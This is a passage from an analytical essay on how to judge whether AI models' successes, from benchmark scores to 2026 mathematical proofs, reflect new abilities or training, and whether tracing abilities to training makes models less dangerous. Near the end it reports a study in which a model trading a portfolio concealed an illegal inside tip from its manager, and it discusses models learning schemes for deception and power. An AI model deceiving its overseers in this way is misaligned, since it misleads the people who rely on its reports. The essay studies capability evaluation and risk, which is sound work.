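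We can't tell from a refusal whether Claude could have solved the problem. The open-weight models may have failed because decoding fills their working text with material they then have to ignore. In a separate test, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, and the open-weight models did worse on the last problem than on a problem given alone. So a long preamble can make a model do worse even when nothing is disguised.

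Success on the disguised problems is also ambiguous, because they had the same answers as the originals. A model could decode a problem, recognize it, and recall the answer. The same is true of the problems in GSM-SEM.

As with the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, researchers can test an extra demand separately, for instance by asking the model only to decode the text. They can also look at the model's mistakes. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), earlier studies usually report how much performance fell but not how the model failed. A model has probably memorized something if it gives the original problem's answer to a problem with new numbers, but probably hasn't if it makes a slip in long division.

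### Cues that give the answer away

A model can also correctly answer a question it has never seen without having the ability the question is supposed to test. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof and straightened up at the right number of taps, and Hans stopped when they moved.

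Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for similar cues in 19 multiple-choice tests for language models. They trained simple statistical programs to predict the right option from features such as the words and pairs of words in the question. Such a program cannot follow a legal argument or reason about cause and effect. The researchers measured its success with Cohen's kappa:

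κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

If a test has two equally likely answers and a program is right 60 per cent of the time, κ is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. The programs scored above 0.2 on nine of the 19 tests, and above 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying.

This shows only that a language model could use such cues, so Pacchiardi and colleagues checked whether 44 models did better on the questions that the simple programs had got right. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did, but the statistical evidence was only moderate, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. The models are also at least two years old. Pfungst's approach would be more convincing because it changes only the cue.

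Researchers can also change a problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave small models problems with rules that contradicted what they had learned. For example, a problem might state that the angles of a triangle add up to 200 degrees. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 64.2 to 36 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter one. The researchers conclude that the models were repeating learned answers instead of applying the new rule. That is plausible, but a model might also treat a false rule as an error and correct it, which would be reasonable in most other settings.

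Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik ran a similar test with tools in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They asked children, adults and several language models to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler goes with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. The models were better at saying which objects go together than at finding new uses for them, and they did worse than the children at choosing the object that would work. Like Cook and Fowler's two boxes, the task separates choosing something for its effect from choosing it out of habit.

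That study tested models from early 2023 or before, so it is poor evidence about current ones. Repeating the questions with a current model would not settle much either. The teapot answer has since been published and may be in the model's training data, so researchers would need to ask about new objects.

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 with people on 258 experiments, mostly about everyday reasoning. Larger and newer models answered more like people. On the experiments that used text, the best model's answers had an R² of 0.59 with people's average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the human participants were split into two halves, the R² between the halves was 0.93. These scores measure how closely answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct. If half the people in an experiment chose the ruler,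 a model that always chose the teapot would match them badly, even if the teapot was the right choice. The newer models' closer fit is therefore only indirect evidence about whether they have become better at finding new tools.

### When researchers cannot search the data

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can rarely prove that a question or its answer was absent from it. Altering the question does not solve this. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) put new names and numbers into school mathematics problems and found that three models scored 0.7 to 4.6 points lower, but it acknowledges that even the altered problems might have been in the pretraining data.

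Another check is to withhold the material a model would need to solve a problem and see whether it gives the answer anyway. *Reveree* (2026) studied challenges in which a model has to analyse a program and find a hidden string. In the picoCTF collection, models could recall the strings from the descriptions alone, yet renaming and rewording these challenges lowered the success rate by at most 5 points. Rewording hurt performance more on another collection, NYU-CTF, where the models had recalled very little. Models can evidently pass an altered-task test even on problems they have memorized.

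A problem is much less likely to be in the training data if researchers write it after the developer has finished collecting data, or base it on invented facts and rules, as in the controlled-training experiments. A new problem may still be an old one with different details, so these methods are better at ruling out a memorized answer than a memorized method of solving the problem.

When a company keeps its training data secret, someone who thinks an answer was in the data usually can't show it, and someone who thinks the answer was new can't show that it was absent. Both have to judge from the answer itself how likely it is to have been there. A sum with small numbers is almost certainly somewhere in the data, while a long proof of something that specialists had been trying to prove for decades almost certainly is not.

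## What AI results in mathematics and science show about novelty

The age of an open problem is good evidence that a model's proof is new only if specialists did not already have a proof. In October 2025, OpenAI publicly misjudged whether they did.

### Ten problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists about 1,000 of the many problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had found answers to ten problems "listed as open" there. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved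 the problems.

The Decoder explained at the time that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. People had misread the label before. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of them had been solved years earlier.

GPT-5 retrieved existing work, although finding a forgotten paper with a different title and notation is useful. Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through similar literature searches. In many other cases, models pieced together existing theorems, which is closer to recombination.

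Biologists made a similar mistake about Betty's wire bending. The risk of this mistake is greatest for obscure problems. If a famous problem were solved, hundreds of people would hear about it within days, so the claim that nobody has solved it is much safer to believe.

### Old tools in a neglected direction

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew of other grids that do slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than those.

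The proof drew on algebraic number theory, a different part of mathematics. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* describes it as a clever application of existing ideas. The specialists in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* mostly agree. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. She says the experts who studied the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had missed something.

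Wood may be right, but any solution looks closer once we have seen it, and experts hadn't found this one in 80 years. The tools were available to everyone, and a large part of the solution was deciding to use them to look for a counterexample to a conjecture that nearly everyone believed.

Another example came in August 2026, with an AI-generated proof about networks of points joined by lines. The problem was whether one can always choose loops that together run along every line exactly twice. The proof showed that eight loops are enough, provided that no large parts of the network are joined by only a single line. Scientific American reported that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and combined methods people had already tried. The magazine suggested that AI companies keep finding easy problems "disguised as hard ones".

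Both results recombined existing ideas, and no one had found them before. They show that a problem can stay open for decades even when solving it doesn't require a new kind of idea, so its age is a poor measure of how original the solution had to be.

### VP ≠ VNP

The autumn results are harder to dismiss as easy problems that mathematicians had overlooked. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979, and many researchers had worked on it as a step towards settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

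The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and each column. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, and the permanent adds them all. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

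Anthropic's model proved that there isn't one. Any procedure that uses only addition and multiplication needs at least about

2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

steps for an n-by-n table, ignoring a constant in the exponent. An efficient procedure would need at most n² steps, or n³, or some other fixed power. Here the power itself keeps growing, though very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches 2 when n is 256 and 3 when n is about 134 million. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and so grows more slowly still. The best known method takes around 2ⁿ steps, which leaves a huge gap, but either bound is enough to settle Valiant's question.

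In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists the methods in Anthropic's proof. The proof first divides the problem into two cases, using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, which Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. A rank argument, which limits how many independent rows a small calculation can produce, handles one case. Diagonalization, which goes back to Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century, handles the other. Given any list of infinite sequences, diagonalization constructs a sequence that differs from the first in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so the new sequence cannot be on the list.

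So each of the main tools can be traced to a person and a date. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but adds that both proofs first carry out a "highly nontrivial" compression. That step seems to make the old trick work here, and it is the most likely place for a new idea. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist that the result goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Gur and Fortnow could both be right because, as with the pigeons, the parts look old or new depending on how finely we describe them. For example, a "variant" of Strassen's method may contain much that Strassen never thought of.

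For about 25 years, the main human approach to the question had been the Geometric Complexity Theory program, which uses algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry. Neither proof followed that approach. Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, and Fortnow could not say what this means for the program. The model at least did more than complete a plan specialists had already laid out.

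Aaronson's first impression was that the two companies' proofs use similar techniques. We would expect this if the approach was a short step from the published literature, since any strong model would then be likely to find it. The similarity would be good evidence of this if the two efforts were independent, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

### A code that nobody recognized

The best candidate for a new component comes from a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026, among solutions to 372 open problems. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which every point in a network gets a colour, and each line between two points has a rule that determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other. If all the rules can be obeyed at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the rules from there. The computer scientist Subhash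 Khot conjectured that if nearly all the rules can be obeyed at once, but not all, it is extremely hard even to distinguish the puzzle from one where hardly any can be.

Proofs in this field usually rely on a code that replaces each colour with a long string of symbols, designed so that a few spot checks show whether the string is genuine. Researchers already had several, including the long code and the short code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the night it appeared. In messages that Aaronson published in *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by means of "some crazy recursive construction", and called it "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and the short code.

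This is strong testimony, because few people would be better at recognizing a borrowed code. But it was a first reaction to a paper that Moshkovitz found almost impossible to read without AI help, and whose citations seemed "often irrelevant and confusing". A recursive construction builds something complicated by repeating a simpler step, so the steps may turn out to be familiar even though the code is not. Moshkovitz also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. If so, a model that thought about the problem as people do might have found that proof first.

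### Proofs with missing credits or missing explanations

In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the kind of theory that physicists now use for the forces inside atomic nuclei. Its predictions agree with experiments, but physicists get them by approximation, and nobody had shown that the full quantum theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved that it does. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, proving that the theory's particles cannot be arbitrarily light, is still open.

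OpenAI assigned an outside team of experts to each of its three main October announcements. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the experts' tasks included checking which earlier work the proofs drew on. The other two announcements were a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, and an unexpectedly fast method for a large family of logic puzzles.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the result but wrote that the earlier work on which it rests "is not properly credited". Their statement did not identify that work, so it is hard to know how much the model added. They also found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

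The second point is also relevant to novelty. Mathematicians now often have proofs checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, just as someone had to check what "open" meant on Bloom's website.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 using the company's models, but experts so far have almost nothing to say about the ideas in the proof. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1 ÷ ln(x), there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, and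 the square root of a million is 1,000. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, and expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and reconstruct them in their own terms. Until then, nobody can say whether the proof contains a new method or uses only known ones.

It does not always take so long. In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method for solving those logic puzzles must be. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a follow-up proof intended to be simple, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Since specialists could restate the ideas so quickly, the ideas were probably close to ones they already had.

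### If the result were a protein

In a laboratory, failures are easier to count, but it can be harder to tell what the model contributed. Suppose a language model, working with specialized design programs, produces 100 new proteins meant to attach to certain target molecules, and 10 of them do. To judge the model's contribution, we would need to know how often proteins designed by the specialized programs alone attach to the same targets.

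Epstein's approach would be to leave out one component at a time. Running the specialized programs without the language model, on the same targets and with the same number of laboratory tests, would show what the language model added. Running the language model alone would show whether the specialized programs were necessary. Researchers would also need to compare the successful proteins with known ones, because a protein whose sequence is in no database can still be a minor variation on a well-studied one.

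### What a success leaves out

The mathematical results pass the first test of a new performance better than any animal experiment except those with fully controlled training, because nobody had the answer and so the model could not have copied it. The results provide much less evidence about how often a model succeeds, or how.

Companies announce the problems that their models solve. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received before the October 2026 release. If all 372 solutions came from that set, the model must have failed on well over 3,000 others. A fixed set of problems gives a clearer record because readers know how many the model tried. For example, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in a research-level challenge.

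Failures matter less here than they did for Washoe's "water bird", because random typing could not plausibly have produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP. A 10 per cent success rate on problems that nobody had solved is still extraordinary. The failures matter mainly when we need the model to solve one particular problem.

The failures matter more if we want to know whether the model had an insight in Köhler's sense, because that requires a sudden solution without visible trial and error. The public sees the finished proof and almost none of the attempts. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach their solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids. The same proof could have come from one good idea followed by a long calculation, or after thousands of failed attempts that a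 proof checker rejected.

Companies could find out much more without retraining anything. They could rerun the model many times on the same problem and see how often it takes the same route. They could also search the discarded attempts for earlier versions of the main idea and trace when each piece first appeared. If a new code for the Unique Games proof emerged gradually from hundreds of near misses, for example, the process would look more like Thorndike's cats than like Sultan's pause in front of the box, though the code would be equally new.

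### How mathematicians give credit

Mathematicians expect proofs to build on earlier work. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, an equation that gradually smooths out a curved space, and he later developed a plan for using it to prove the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman completed the proof in 2002 and 2003 by adding powerful ideas to Hamilton's method. Mathematicians credit Perelman with the theorem and Hamilton with the approach. Perelman later refused the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize, partly because he thought Hamilton's contribution was just as important.

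By this standard, resting on earlier work does not count against the Yang–Mills proof. The committee complained that OpenAI had not properly acknowledged that work, which is a fault in a paper but does not make its theorem less new. The same question arose over Navier–Stokes. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he had made with Alpöge on related problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work built on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

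Authorship conventions work less well when the machine supplies the ideas. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, a problem specialists had struggled with for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they say that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", and that they themselves checked, simplified and clarified the work. A graduate student who had supplied those ideas would have been listed as an author.

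Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Will We Judge?* that papers in theoretical computer science list their authors alphabetically, so it was already difficult to tell who had done what. A group of theorists now proposes that hiring committees look at no more than three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and test more carefully whether the candidate understands them. The Clay Institute has not decided who should get the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules were written before AI.

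These results give no reason to call a model's proof unoriginal for combining known tools if we would call the same proof original from a person. People may still have a kind of originality that models lack. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow suspects that P versus NP needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". But people have not come up with those techniques either, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Fortnow also admits to having misjudged AI before. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of an informal proof, but less than five years later models were finding the proofs themselves.

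## Does reducibility to training make a model less dangerous

For a mathematician, the origin of a model's ideas affects who deserves the credit. Some researchers think that the origin of a model's abilities also affects how much we should fear it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. What a model learned in training explains its impressive ability.
2. An ability that training explains is not a new ability.
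3. Only new abilities make models a threat.
4. So the threat is smaller than it seemed.

Hardly anyone states the argument this bluntly, but a similar argument links a 2024 study of language models to the claim that they pose no threat to humanity's survival.

### What Lu and colleagues found

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci give the example of three-digit addition in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Dangerous abilities could appear in the same way, and developers might get no warning.

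Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier tests had confused what a model can do with the way researchers prompt it (*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the text it receives. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave a base model the examples 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, then asked for 8 + 3 (*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*). The model answered 12 because each sum in the examples was one too large.

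Most of the models people use have also had instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks worded as instructions. They can usually attempt a task without seeing any examples of it. Lu and colleagues tested what models could do without instruction tuning or examples. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), which ranged from 60 million to 175 billion parameters. The experiments covered 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier researchers had reported as emergent.

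Without examples or instruction tuning, the models did little better than guessing on nearly all the tasks. Berti and colleagues report that the two exceptions were a quiz about Hinduism, which mainly requires memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Instruction-tuned models could solve many tasks without examples, but these were largely the same tasks that base models could solve with examples. Lu and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning mostly gives people another way to trigger in-context learning. They concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge together account for the apparently emergent abilities.

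Removing the examples and the instruction tuning is a little like Epstein leaving climbing out of a pigeon's training. Performance collapses when both are gone, so the model needs at least one of them. But this doesn't tell us what the model does with the examples. One of the puzzles that base models can solve only with examples describes the order of five books on a shelf and asks which is leftmost. Examples of other puzzles show the model what kind of answer to give, but it still has to work out the order of these five books. The term "in-context learning" only describes the conditions under which the model succeeds, and Hull had a similar complaint about Maier's explanation of the rats.

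In a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, three members of the team (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and found that their scores correlated with those of the same base models given examples. They suggest that the pretraining data limits what both kinds of model can do. The correlation is good evidence that instruction tuning adds little to the range of tasks a model can solve. It is weaker evidence about the pretraining data, because the researchers did not examine that data and some tasks may be easier for any model. Their largest model also had only 13 billion parameters.

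### What the University of Bath announced

The published abstract of the 2024 paper ends by saying that models' capabilities "should not be overestimated". A 2023 version also said that the findings eased safety concerns, but the published abstract omits that claim.

The University of Bath (2024) went much further in its announcement, saying that language models do not threaten humanity's existence because they cannot learn new skills by themselves, and that they remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It acknowledged that people could still misuse them. It also predicted that larger models would write better and follow more detailed prompts, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

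The experiments did not test most of this. They measured how models that existed by 2023 performed on 22 short language tasks, none of which involved doing anything dangerous. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, a co-author of the paper, made the link to safety. People had feared that bigger models would unpredictably acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning, and he thought the study showed that this fear was "not valid". That is a fair reply to people who worried only because test scores jumped suddenly, but not to people who expect models to become dangerous gradually, or because developers train them to plan.

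Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who led the research, was more careful, saying in the same announcement that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Gurevych thought the evidence did not show that the complex thinking skills people associate with particular threats had emerged, and that researchers should concentrate on other risks, such as fake news. The German announcement, TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), was headed with the statement that independent, complex thinking was "not (yet) possible after all". The "yet" is an important qualification that the Bath version lacks. Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, repeated the stronger claim for policymakers, adding that only a completely different technology might pose such a threat in future.

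### What happened to the forecast

The forecast about reasoning was wrong. Berti and colleagues already doubted that the 2024 findings applied to newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 per cent on a test of PhD-level science questions. Leaked answers can inflate test scores, but they cannot explain the proof of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had proved it before. Finding the proof took complex reasoning by any ordinary standard.

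These results do not refute the experiments, because developers did more than make the models of 2023 bigger. They also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and let the models write out long chains of reasoning. Lu and colleagues may well have been right about what scale alone had done, and their forecast failed partly because developers changed the training. Anyone who explains an ability by a model's past training and then predicts what later models will be unable to do runs the same risk.

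Bonial and colleagues still defended a version of the view in October 2026. They argue that a model extrapolates from its training data and that the prompt steers it towards the relevant part. They think models can remember and understand material but cannot really apply it to new situations. However, much of their evidence is old, such as a test in which the best model, a version of Flan-T5, identified social blunders about half as often as children aged 9 to 11.

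They also count "solving a new, unseen problem" with previously learned information as application. The recent proofs seem to meet that definition easily. Bonial and colleagues could reply that their claims cover only models that work with text alone, not agents or models with tools, which may include the systems that produced the proofs. That limit is reasonable for a scientific claim, but it removes most of the reassurance, because the systems that worry people most are agents with tools.

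### Whether the premises hold

In the broadest sense, training explains everything a language model does, perhaps together with the prompt. If that were enough to make an ability harmless, no language model could be dangerous. An argument that an ability is less dangerous because training explains it therefore needs a narrower claim about how training explains it, such as that the model memorized the answer or combined skills it had learned separately.

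A trained ability can still be new if it recombines learned behaviors. Epstein's pigeons had learned every part of their solution and still did something none of them had done before. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a related mistake, which it calls the "Redescription Fallacy". Critics commit it when they deny that a model could capture some mental capacity because its operations are only statistics or next-token prediction. Describing those operations in simpler terms does not show that the model lacks the capacity.

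Researchers can also define ability without mentioning its source. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability if its average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. It calls an ability latent if prompting or a similar intervention can bring it out, and absent if the model would need more training. An average over prompts can understate the danger, because someone trying to misuse a model needs only one prompt that works, and can then share it.

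The weakest claim in the argument is that only new abilities are dangerous. The Bath team's own examples of real risks are fake news and fraud, which require little more than fluent writing. Summerfield and colleagues give an example of behavior that is worrying because it comes from training. The text that models learn from is full of people's schemes for deceiving others and gaining power, so it seems reasonable to expect models to copy and generalize them.

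Bonial and colleagues also separate capability, which is whether a system can do something, from propensity, which is whether it tends to. In one experiment they describe, a model managed an imaginary share portfolio under pressure from its bosses and received an illegal inside tip. When a manager later asked about its trading, it sometimes concealed the tip. They think prompts can bring out behaviour like this without the model having any intentions of its own. Perhaps the scenario cued patterns it had learned from stories about crooked traders. If so, we should hesitate to call the model a schemer, but the manager was still misled.

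A better version of the claim is that unpredictable abilities are especially dangerous because nobody has prepared for them. This is true, but Lu's explanation does not make abilities fully predictable. In that explanation, in-context learning gets steadily stronger as models grow, until it is strong enough to solve a given task. Knowing that it is getting stronger is not enough to predict which task models will be able to solve next.

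Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in ability come from marking answers as either right or wrong, and that progress looks smooth if models get partial credit. Berti and colleagues object that if a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. Partial credit seems even less relevant to danger, because someone who wants a working program gains nothing from one that nearly works.

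Berti and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, each model tended either to have it or to lack it, and the share that had it rose smoothly with size. A company that can afford to train only one very large model could therefore still be surprised by its abilities.

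### What a test result is worth

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, how reliably, and for whom. Suppose a model completes some harmful task in 5 per cent of attempts. Someone who can easily check the results could run it 50 times and have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, but someone who can't tell a good result from a bad one has to trust a single answer, which has a 5 per cent chance of being right. We can work this out without knowing where the model's ability came from.

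If testers have measured a model on the dangerous task itself, the origin of its performance adds little information about what it can do now. They should still ask whether the measurement was thorough. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a score depends on the model, the software around it, the effort spent drawing out its abilities, the choice of tasks, and whether the model has seen the answers. A low score may only mean that the testers put in too little effort.

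Origin matters more for tasks that nobody has tested. Testers often can't safely run the dangerous task, so they use a related one and infer the rest. Here is an example with invented numbers. Before testing, we think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can do the dangerous task. A model that can do it passes the related test 90 per cent of the time, and a model that can't do it passes 20 per cent of the time. If the model passes, then

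P(able, given a pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%

Now suppose the answers have leaked into the training data, so 80 per cent of models that lack the ability pass. The denominator becomes 0.27 + 0.56, and a pass raises our estimate only to about 33 per cent. If we think a leak is as likely as not, models that lack the ability pass half the time on average.

| What we know about the test | Unable models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
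|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked answers | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| A leak is as likely as not | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Leaked answers | 80% | 33% | 18% |

Learning that the model had memorized the answers lowers the estimated probability that it is dangerous from 44 to 33 per cent. That is still slightly above the 30 per cent we started with, so the pass remains very weak evidence of danger and shouldn't be taken as a sign that the model is safe.

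Suppose we learn instead that the answers had not leaked and that the model solved the problem by combining skills it already had. The estimate then rises from 44 to 66 per cent. Someone who heard only that the ability "reduces to training" would not know whether to raise or lower the estimate. The rise depends on the dangerous task needing a similar combination. If it needs something different, a model that can do the dangerous task may be no more likely to pass the test than one that cannot, and we then learn nothing about the danger from the result.

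Testers can rarely be sure that there was no leak. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the testers' method and access. Testers would do better to choose a figure between 20 and 50 per cent than to assume that the test was clean.

A leaked test can still be useful for comparing models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) notes that if every model has memorized a test to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the models can do the dangerous task, which is what we usually want to know.

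### When an explanation by training should change the estimate

Leaked test answers are the clearest reason to lower an estimate of how dangerous a model is, except when the harmful thing is the text itself, such as a set of instructions. A model that has memorized the instructions can reproduce them, so memorization is itself the dangerous ability. *Benchmark Contamination* also mentions that agents can find answers during a test. That makes the test less informative about reasoning, but an agent that can look up a test answer may also be able to look up a method for causing harm.

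Another good reason to consider a model less dangerous is that it lacks a skill the dangerous task requires. Such a model should fail for the same reason as the pigeons that had never learned to climb. Testers should check for the skill both separately and within a longer task, because some models, like a few of Qu's, can use a skill only as part of a longer solution. This reason holds only if the user can't supply the missing skill, and a user probably can if any technician knows it.

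The estimate should also fall if the task requires a longer combination than the model can manage. Yuan's model was unreliable at four steps, so we would expect it to do poorly on ten. Even a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. It will do much better if it can notice and correct its mistakes, so testers need to know whether the dangerous task leaves room for correction.

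Finally, a model may know all the parts of a task but never have learned to put them together, because it had no chance to practise. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward, and in some kinds of work success is hard to recognize or takes months to confirm. This justifies a lower estimate only until someone finds a way to check the work.

Explaining a model's behavior as a recombination of things it learned in training is no reason to think the model is less dangerous if it can already make that combination reliably. Naming a general process, such as "in-context learning", is no reason either, unless someone also shows what that process cannot do.

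Tracing an ability to training should sometimes raise the estimate of its danger, particularly if the parts the model combined are common and easy to obtain. Suppose a model has worked out how to do something harmful by joining three steps that appear in many textbooks. Other developers' models have almost certainly learned the same steps, and smaller models that anyone can download may soon be able to join them. Deleting a few documents from the training data would not help much. If the ability had depended on one rare document, the developer might have removed that document. The estimate should also rise if the ability comes from a clever prompt, since a prompt is easy to copy.

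### Morgan's Canon and estimates of risk

Morgan's Canon is the rule against explaining an act by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. It may be a good reason not to say that a language model understands or intends something, but it is not a reason to assume the model is less dangerous.

A simple mental process can have a large effect. Thorndike's cats got out of their boxes whether or not they understood the loop that opened them, so keeping them in would have required a better latch.

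The Canon also allows researchers to withhold judgement, but people who have to decide about risk cannot. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40 per cent chance that a model can make and follow long plans. A psychologist can properly decline to attribute planning to it until someone rules out the simpler explanations. A developer deciding whether to release the model has to act on that 40 per cent rather than treat it as zero. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems by their behaviour, repeats the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning against confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of absence.

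Summerfield and colleagues separate the two questions. They want much stricter standards before anyone says that a model is scheming, and they say the reason is that they take the risk seriously.

Reversing the Canon and always assuming the worst would be just as wrong. Tayyar Madabushi complains that talk of existential threats discourages people from using a helpful technology and distracts them from fraud and fake news. Both effects are real harms and should count in deciding what to do, but they aren't evidence about what a model can do.

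### What models can't yet do without help

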